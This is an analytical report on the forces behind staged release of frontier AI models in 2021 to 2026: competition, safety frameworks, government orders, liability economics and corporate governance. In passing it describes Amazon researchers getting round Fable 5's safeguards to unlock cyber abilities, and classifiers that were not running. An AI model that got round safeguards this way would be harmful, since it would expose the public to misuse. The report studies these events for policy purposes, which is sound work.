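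Google's handling of LaMDA is a good test of commercial incentives because competitive pressure changed much faster than the model did. Google presented LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021 but did not let the public use it for more than a year. From August 2022, small groups could try a few limited demonstrations in Google's AI Test Kitchen app. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a lighter version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, and opened a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

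Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. LaMDA can hardly have become much safer in that time, but a rival now had a popular product in a market next to Google's search business. The commercial risk of waiting explains the timing much better than the danger of the model does.

Commercial incentives may also explain why Google waited. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company was moving more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers posed a greater risk to its reputation. Google therefore bore a large share of the expected harm from false or offensive answers. ChatGPT's launch shortened Google's wait, but Google still released Bard in stages, giving it to trusted testers before opening the waiting list.

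The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

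A rival's release increases the commercial cost of waiting and reduces the harm that waiting can prevent. OpenAI justified the clause by the change in risk, which is a reasonable ground for releasing sooner. But both changes happen at once, so it would be hard to tell from outside which one motivated the company. Anthropic's June release of Mythos-class models did not clearly meet the clause's condition, because Anthropic said it had strengthened its cyber safeguards first. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in August is therefore a weak test of the clause.

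In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the frontier safety framework it introduced in 2023, Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safeguards for them. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in May 2025 that, according to Anthropic, this gave the company an economic reason to build safeguards in time, because otherwise it would have nothing new to sell. In the invented example, the developer could no longer earn its $50 million a week by skipping the safeguards, so it would have to build them faster to release sooner.

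This works only if the company can't easily withdraw the promise. TIME noted that Anthropic could change the policy at will, and by then the company had already loosened a smaller commitment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released its first model under its third level of safeguards without first fully defining the fourth, although it had promised to do so in its 2023 policy. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

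Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further by dropping the promise to pause development when Anthropic could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei later defended the change as a matter of flexibility. The change is close to the race model's prediction that, when capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

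Six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners, its most cautious release so far. Anyone who had predicted this decision from the weakened promise would have been wrong. But by Amodei's account Anthropic had a lead of several months at the time, so the new policy left room for caution and the commercial hypothesis would also have predicted some. A better test would be how Anthropic releases a dangerous model when it is level with its rivals or behind them.

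### The race to the top

Amodei claims that market forces can reward caution as well as speed, and calls this a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as making safety something on which AI companies compete. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

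If Amodei is right, the calculation above leaves out a benefit of waiting. The hypothetical developer lost $200 million by delaying for six weeks, but the delay would still be profitable if it improved the developer's reputation enough to attract recruits and customers worth more than that. But Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". In September he argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time without putting them at a commercial disadvantage, which would be less of a help if waiting were already profitable.

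The example of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, supports his account. Anthropic committed to them in September and OpenAI followed. However, thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully delivered the promised access, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. Companies may be more willing to copy a rival's announcement of a responsible practice than to carry out the practice.

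Thezvi also doubts that recruits who cite a safety practice care about it as much as they seem to, since anyone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture. Other companies may therefore overestimate how much such practices matter to candidates. He adds that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic encourages its rivals to build powerful AI faster as well as more responsibly. Amodei partly agrees, saying that leading the field gives a company more influence to raise others' standards but also speeds everyone up.

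OpenAI restricted Astra four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, but this may not be evidence of a race to the top, in which developers copy a rival's responsible practices. Astra's own cyber abilities gave OpenAI a reason to restrict it, so OpenAI might have done the same if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. That release would have given OpenAI a further reason, because it would have been a public example of what goes wrong.

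### The costs Anthropic claims to have paid

Amodei defended Anthropic's record most fully in October 2026, when he replied to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin, Calvin made his criticism on 19 October, after a leaked draft of an AI safety bill had caused a backlash against the company, and Amodei replied on 21 October.

According to thezvi, Calvin gave nine reasons for doubting that Anthropic meant what it said about slowing down. Four concerned its growth: a team designing its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude's leading role in 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and heavy internal spending on faster AI research. Two concerned its rules: version 3.0 of the scaling policy, and a weaker framework, written for legal compliance, that had no binding provisions on internal deployment. The other three were a letter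 to Congress that played down hacking incidents involving Claude, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei treated the growth as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the changes to the rules. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and improved safety. They included delaying Mythos, supporting California's SB 53 safety law, publicly calling for the government to have the power to block model releases, adopting strict biological safeguards, and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China.

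If Anthropic really bore these costs, its actions are costly signals, meaning acts that a company without the same commitment would not take. But most of them are weak evidence about how it releases models. Only the Mythos delay restricted who could use a new model, and Amodei said that releasing it to everyone would have been much more economically rational. The biological safeguards limit what models will do for almost all users, which is closer to trusted access. Support for laws and export controls may show that the leadership cares about safety, but a company could lobby for both and still release every model to everyone at once.

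The list is also hard to reconcile with the race to the top. Amodei argues that caution benefits a company by attracting recruits and customers, but also that Anthropic's caution was very expensive. Both could be true if the costs come now and the benefits later, or if the benefits go mostly to the industry as a whole. But then a company that considers only its own finances would still have little reason to copy Anthropic. He gives the example of biology, where at least some customers prefer less caution, and competitors win them from Anthropic by advertising more permissive models.

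Thezvi accepts that the decisions were expensive and doesn't think any of them were schemes, but he suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. If so, the decisions are weaker evidence about its motives, in either direction. For instance, a shortage of computing power would mean the Mythos delay cost Anthropic less than it seems.

### November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed a set of delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued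 testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Both restrictions come close to staged deployment, since Anthropic made wider access depend on better safeguards. However, it did not publish the standard that the classifiers had to meet, which weakens the evidence that it adopted staged deployment. The internal limit is more unusual, because developers have the least commercial reason to announce a restriction at the internal stage, when no customer is waiting for an explanation.

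The six-week delay was separate and concerned training. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, or longer if the company's safety work was not ready. Anthropic planned to use the time partly to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and it set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Like OpenAI's summer pause, this does not count as staging.

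Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. The wait restricts internal deployment, but it ends after 14 days regardless of test results. It could become a real stage if Anthropic decided in advance which findings would extend it.

It is unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because competitors are so close. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing, so the products that would earn money that quarter arrived on schedule. The prospectus had also disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in October. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay presented to a different audience, which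 is plausible but not established, and adds that outsiders can't check either date. On the commercial hypothesis, this was a good time for Anthropic to be cautious, because it had just raised about $81 billion from the public and had a new product on sale, so it could afford to wait more easily than most companies.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Several other things happened on the same day, so the rise is not proof that the market rewards restraint, though a supporter of the race to the top might take it that way.

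AI shares were recovering generally. Benzinga's *Anthropic Rallies 12%, Alphabet Jumps 6% as AI Rebound Rolls On* (2026) reported a large rise at Alphabet, a competitor that had announced no such delay. Anthropic's recovery had also begun before the essay appeared. Its shares were rising for a second session after falling 26.5% in four days, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). By 3 December they had reached a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A stock this volatile can move 15% without any news about safety.

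Some investors also had to buy Anthropic shares, because funds that track an index must hold the shares in it. MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month, across all the major indexes. Only about 6% of the company was available to trade, by Morningstar's figure in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq*. Heavy buying of so few shares can raise the price a lot, whatever the buyers think of a training delay.

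As well as the delay, Amodei's essay contained a proposal for laws that would slow every frontier developer. An investor might have liked the prospect of slower competitors while disliking Anthropic's own pause. To isolate the effect of the delay, an analyst would need to know how Anthropic's shares usually move when other AI shares rise, but on 30 November there were only six earlier days of trading to estimate this from.

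## Government pressure, law and liability

Amodei's November proposal would have governments slow every frontier developer at once. Governments already influence releases in less sweeping ways. Officials can ask or order a company to hold back a particular model, legislators can set legal requirements that apply to every release, and courts can order a company to pay damages after its model has helped someone do harm.

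Government requests and orders, standing legal duties, and liability should affect staged deployment in different ways. If requests and orders drive it, restrictions should begin when officials take an interest in a model and end soon after they approve it. A standing duty should change the practices of every developer the law covers, at about the time the law takes effect. Liability should matter most where a company could lose an expensive lawsuit, whether or not officials are involved.

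### June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review process for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

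This is the outline of a staged deployment, with the government first, trusted partners next and presumably everyone else last. But the order sets no test that models must pass between steps, and participation is voluntary for developers. Under the order, the section also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or advance clearance. Officials had considered stronger versions. The Internet Governance Project, a research group wary of security agencies reviewing technology before release, reports that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30 and that an earlier proposal would have resembled drug approval.

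A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic first previewed these models, it said broader access would depend on building sufficient safeguards. This is better evidence than Amodei's account in October, because Anthropic stated the condition before it knew whether it could meet it. Fable's release was therefore the last step of a staged deployment that Anthropic had chosen for itself.

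It lasted three days. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included foreigners inside the United States, among them the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Peter Swire, quoted in Scientific American, thinks the administration intended this shutdown and used export controls because they were the legal tool it had. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

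When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. The same day, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what it called "certain trusted partners", though Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, note that Fable 5 stayed under restriction.

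The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### The government's case and its critics

The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Administration officials told Fox Business that the method gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities, and that Amazon and five other companies had found it. They also said they had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new executive order, and that the company then dismissed their concerns. One senior official called this "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic disputed most of this account, saying officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

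Officials have a reasonable argument for acting quickly when they hear that someone has broken a model's safeguards. They can't know at once how far the break extends, and the damage from a serious attack may be much harder to reverse than a few days without a new product. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the US government was also worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence services misusing advanced models.

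Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the facts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the Amazon method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department itself, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Most of this evidence comes from the company, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, read an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters much the same. He found no risk that other public models, some of them Chinese, did not already pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI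 limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the directive. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported roughly 100 signatories three days after the directive, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 a day later. The signatories argued that no real risk justified taking the best models away from the people who repair software. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders have to obey such policies and attackers don't.

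This objection is strong against how the government acted. Nationality poorly predicts who will misuse a model, and the directive took Mythos 5 from vetted defenders even though the reported problem was with Fable 5. The objection is much weaker against staged deployment in general, because Glasswing gave defenders the better model first, as the signatories would presumably want. The government eventually moved towards the same arrangement by restoring defenders' access before the public's.

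Some observers thought the safety reasons were a pretext. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models in February, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in March. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly served in the administration, who said he could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Kahn also quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who wrote on X that Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its own product as a weapon.

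The restriction on GPT-5.6 helps to separate these explanations. Officials limited its launch even though OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and had been showing it the model for about a month. A source told Axios that they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. A grudge against Anthropic can't explain that restriction, but it may explain why Anthropic got an abrupt order after its launch, while OpenAI got a request before launch and could discuss it. So the danger of the model probably decided whether officials stepped in, and the company's relations with Washington may have affected how they did it.

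### Whether a requested restriction counts as adoption

GPT-5.6 meets both parts of the definition of adoption, at least formally. Access was narrow for safety reasons, and wider access depended partly on evidence, since the government supported a broad launch "barring any concerns in the additional testing period", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and that OpenAI was therefore releasing GPT‑5.6 Sol in phases with stronger safeguards. The company planned to use the preview to learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

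But OpenAI did not choose this restriction. Axios reports that the company thought it might need to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said this sort of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to broader availability.

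It is probably fairest to record the GPT-5.6 launch as staged without counting OpenAI as having adopted staged deployment. Without the request from officials, OpenAI might have run a brief and much larger preview, or none. Predictions about the next launch should therefore rest on whether officials are likely to ask again.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 was a recall rather than staged deployment, because nobody learned anything from a first group of users before deciding about a second. The return of the two models looks more like staging. Vetted American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and the public got Fable 5 back after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. That is more specific evidence than anything OpenAI published about widening access to GPT-5.6. However, Anthropic was addressing the government's concerns, and nobody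 outside could see in advance what result would be good enough.

Government pressure can also outlast an order. Thomas and colleagues report that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards before a broad release. In September, OpenAI released Astra first to vetted organisations, without any known order to do so. Astra's capability gave OpenAI good reason to do this, but OpenAI had needed approval for each customer in June and might also have expected trouble if it released a more dangerous model to everyone. Restrictions that companies imposed on themselves after June are therefore slightly weaker evidence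 of their own preferences than Anthropic's restriction in April, which came before any of these interventions.

### Standing duties

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 AI bills in US states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Only a few deal with the release of frontier models, and these mostly require developers to produce documentation.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require developers to release a model to a small group first.

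SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that wrote staged deployment into its framework could face a penalty for skipping a stage. This makes the promise more binding, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to leave it out. Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's legally required framework was weaker than its scaling policy is consistent with companies responding this way.

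New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and resembles California's law in relying on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 similarly relies on documents and audits. Neither requires a developer to release a model in stages. The state laws may not last in their present form, since a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

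The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that follows the code of practice reports on its model to the EU's AI Office and should go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Staged access remains optional. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and companies were slow to meet even the duties to publish documents. Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) listed 39 of the training data summaries that the Act requires as found and 20 as apparently missing.

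Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord has no legal force. Its signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own release steps, but only if the company had set some.

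None of these five texts requires stages. The June executive order comes closest, but it is optional. Where a law and a company's practice match, the company may well have come first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the emerging consensus on frontier AI rules as a "coevolution between governments and companies". Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and California's SB 53 required them more than two years later. So although companies under SB 53 tend to have frameworks, it would be a mistake to conclude that the law produced them.

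### Delays in Europe

Laws that don't mention dangerous capabilities have had a clearer effect on release dates. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The total is 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was affected in both places.

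The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case, and tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main reason, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law appears to be the main barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more difficulty than text models. The UK has similar data protection law but fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there about how the rules apply to language models.

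*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases. But this was a limited test, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data and the EU could not yet enforce them.

These delays resemble staged deployment only in that some users get the model later than others. Releasing a model to every American on the first day does not limit what criminals can do with it. The company chooses the first users by where they live, not by whether they are trustworthy or easy to monitor closely. Europe gets the model when lawyers are satisfied about personal data, even if American users have meanwhile found serious safety problems.

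Counting regional delays as staged deployment could be badly misleading. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases, at 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. By that count, Meta would appear to be the most cautious of the four companies.

Even so, the dataset suggests that companies hold back products when a regulator can fine them and they aren't sure what the rules allow. Delays became less common over time, which GovAI thinks may be partly because guidance became clearer and companies became more commercial and better at compliance. There were no delays to publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI adds that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation. The June directive, for example, cut off every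 European user in one evening.

### Liability and the defensive window

Liability influences those who expect that they may have to pay. In the earlier cost-of-delay example, it made the developer bear more of the harm from a release. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans instead considers liability for a bank that could use the model to defend itself.

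In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A policymaker can give the bank the AI model first, which creates a defensive window in which the bank can search and the attacker can't. The policymaker also decides how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for, and this liability determines how hard the bank searches during the window.

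Gans finds that the bank sometimes shouldn't pay for all the harm, because the attacker reacts to the bank. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon will hurry to find one first, which undoes part of the benefit of the repairs.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a breach does $100 million of harm, and that the bank can spend an extra $4 million on repairs. The window is short, and the chance of a breach depends on what both sides do:

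| | Attacker works at a normal pace | Attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Bank makes basic repairs | 20% | 22% |
| Bank spends $4 million more | 14% | 17% |

Hurrying has a downside for the attacker, so suppose it hurries only if that raises its chance of success by at least 2.5 percentage points. It will then hurry if it expects the extra repairs, since the gain is 3 points (from 14% to 17%), but not otherwise, since the gain is only 2 points (from 20% to 22%).

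If the bank is liable for all the harm, the extra repairs reduce its expected payments by $5 million or $6 million, depending on the attacker's pace. The repairs cost $4 million, so the bank makes them. The attacker hurries, and the chance of a breach is 17%. The expected harm is $17 million, and adding the cost of the extra repairs brings the total to $21 million.

If the bank is liable for only half, the same $4 million repairs save it at most $3 million, so it doesn't make them. The attacker then has no reason to hurry, the chance of a breach is 20%, and the total cost is $20 million. Breaches are more common under partial liability, but society is $1 million better off because the repairs would have prevented only $3 million of harm.

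Full liability is better when the window is longer. The bank can then finish most of its repairs before the attacker gets the model, and hurrying can't make that happen sooner. Suppose the extra $4 million now cuts the chance of a breach from 12% to 6%. The repairs are worthwhile because they prevent $6 million of harm, but a bank that pays for only half the harm would still not make them. Under full liability it would, for a total cost of $10 million. Gans likewise finds that the best level of liability never falls as preparation time grows, and that full liability is optimal when the window is long enough.

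Staged access makes everyone else wait. Suppose the wait costs other users a fifth of what the model is worth to them, and the bank is safe from this model if nobody releases it. If the model is worth less than $12.5 million to other users, withholding it is best, because even after a long window the remaining harm and the repairs cost more than those users would gain. Between $12.5 million and $50 million, staged access with full liability is best. Above $50 million, the wait costs more than the $10 million it saves, so immediate release with partial liability is best. Gans's model produces the same three outcomes, and it also shows that a more valuable AI model can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability.

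Gans also considers what happens when AI gets better at finding flaws for both sides. Staged access then becomes the best policy in more circumstances, but the window need not get longer, because the bank also works faster. On this reasoning, a more dangerous model doesn't necessarily need a longer stage, so the few days that GPT-6 Astra's first partners had it to themselves might not have been careless.

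The weak point of that defence is the time people take to repair software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, points out that the benefits of such access depend partly on the work people do after the AI finds a flaw. If a model finds ten times as many flaws but a company has the same number of engineers to fix them, a short window will leave many flaws unfixed. The study also examines whether disclosing more flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, a problem that would remain after a window closed. The study does support the premise that Glasswing created a real window. Independent evaluations found Mythos Preview far better at finding and exploiting flaws than the strongest public models, American or Chinese, so outsiders had nothing comparable.

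Gans's policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small, which may not be true of an institution running decades of old software. They also describe what a policymaker should choose. A developer that sets its own release date will weigh its own sales and legal risk, and the bank's liability doesn't directly affect either.

A developer's legal risk is hard to estimate and may be low. According to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, software companies disclaim liability in the contracts their users accept, and lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a software developer owes. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability instead. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Strict liability would reward a developer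 for any stage that prevented more harm than it cost, without a court having to decide whether the stage was necessary.

In a law review article on negligence and strict liability for AI, Ramakrishnan treats staged and structured access as one way to release a model. Under negligence, unlike strict liability, a developer pays only if it was careless. If several leading developers stage their most dangerous releases, a court might see a competitor that didn't as careless, and staging would then cost less than the lawsuits it avoids. No such ruling is known to have led to the restrictions on Mythos or Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic also face much the same liability rules, so those rules can't easily explain why Anthropic kept Mythos with partners for two months and OpenAI kept Astra with them for days.

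## Who inside the company can hold back a release

OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to largely the same laws, but they give different people the power to stop a release. The governance hypothesis is that a company is more likely to stage its releases if some person or body inside it can stop a launch, learns of problems in time, and would not be worse off for stopping it.

Holding back a release takes authority, information and independence, and a company can have one without the others. A board's veto is useless if the board learns of a flaw only from news reports. A safety researcher may know about the flaw weeks earlier but have no power to do more than write a memo. The chief executive usually has both the authority and the information, but also has a lot to lose from a delay.

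Some bodies inside a company can only approve or refuse a launch, and they may hesitate to refuse because it is such a drastic step. Others can bring about staged deployment directly by attaching conditions, such as limiting a model to partners until its safeguards improve. If the hypothesis is right, companies with a body that can attach conditions should stage more of their dangerous releases, and at least one such body should have delayed a launch that management wanted.

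### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), this allows its directors to weigh shareholders' profits alongside the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. Directors who delay a model for safety can therefore defend themselves more easily if shareholders sue. But the legal form doesn't require directors to be cautious or give anyone a new power to stop a launch. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the public cannot enforce the stated benefit.

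The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, based on the October 2026 prospectus, that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to elect directors willing to stop it, or threaten to replace those who weren't. That could easily take longer than the few weeks a company takes to decide on a release.

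The founders hold most of the remaining power. Their jointly owned company, Founder LLC, has a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can decide. Public shareholders also have votes, but never enough to win. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), overstated this when it complained that they would have "zero voice". The arrangement mostly helps staged deployment, because public shareholders annoyed by a delay can't replace the board.

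Anthropic also warned investors that such delays were possible. Besides the warning about training pauses, its prospectus says that the company's public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. Investors who have read this will find it hard to claim later that a delay surprised them. But the prospectus also gives reasons to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

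The trust is weaker than its control of the board suggests. Thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule it if the employees support them. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its control also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts the company from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to give a seat on that committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister.

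The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both know large organisations well, but neither has a background in AI safety research. The board also approved version 3.0 of the scaling policy, which dropped the promise to pause, so the board's oversight did not keep Anthropic's strictest commitment in place.

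Under the earlier policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer shared release decisions with the chief executive. Sam McCandlish, one of the seven founders, now holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He leads much of the company's safety work, so he probably learns of problems early, and his colleagues could not easily push him out. But he is much less independent financially. The prospectus lists about 243 million shares under his name, worth roughly $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November. A delay that took 1% off the share price would cost him about $260 million on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but his loss on the remaining 20% would still exceed $50 million.

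Trustees and directors cannot respond to a missing safeguard if the company itself believes it is switched on. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not spotted the gap earlier.

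The trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. thezvi, who would have asked for one, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. Requesting a review takes little effort and delays nothing, so a trust that hasn't used this power seems unlikely to replace directors over a launch.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI gives a small committee direct power over releases. In 2024, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that the company was turning its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria. At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a business with capped profits. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit,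 now called the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls.

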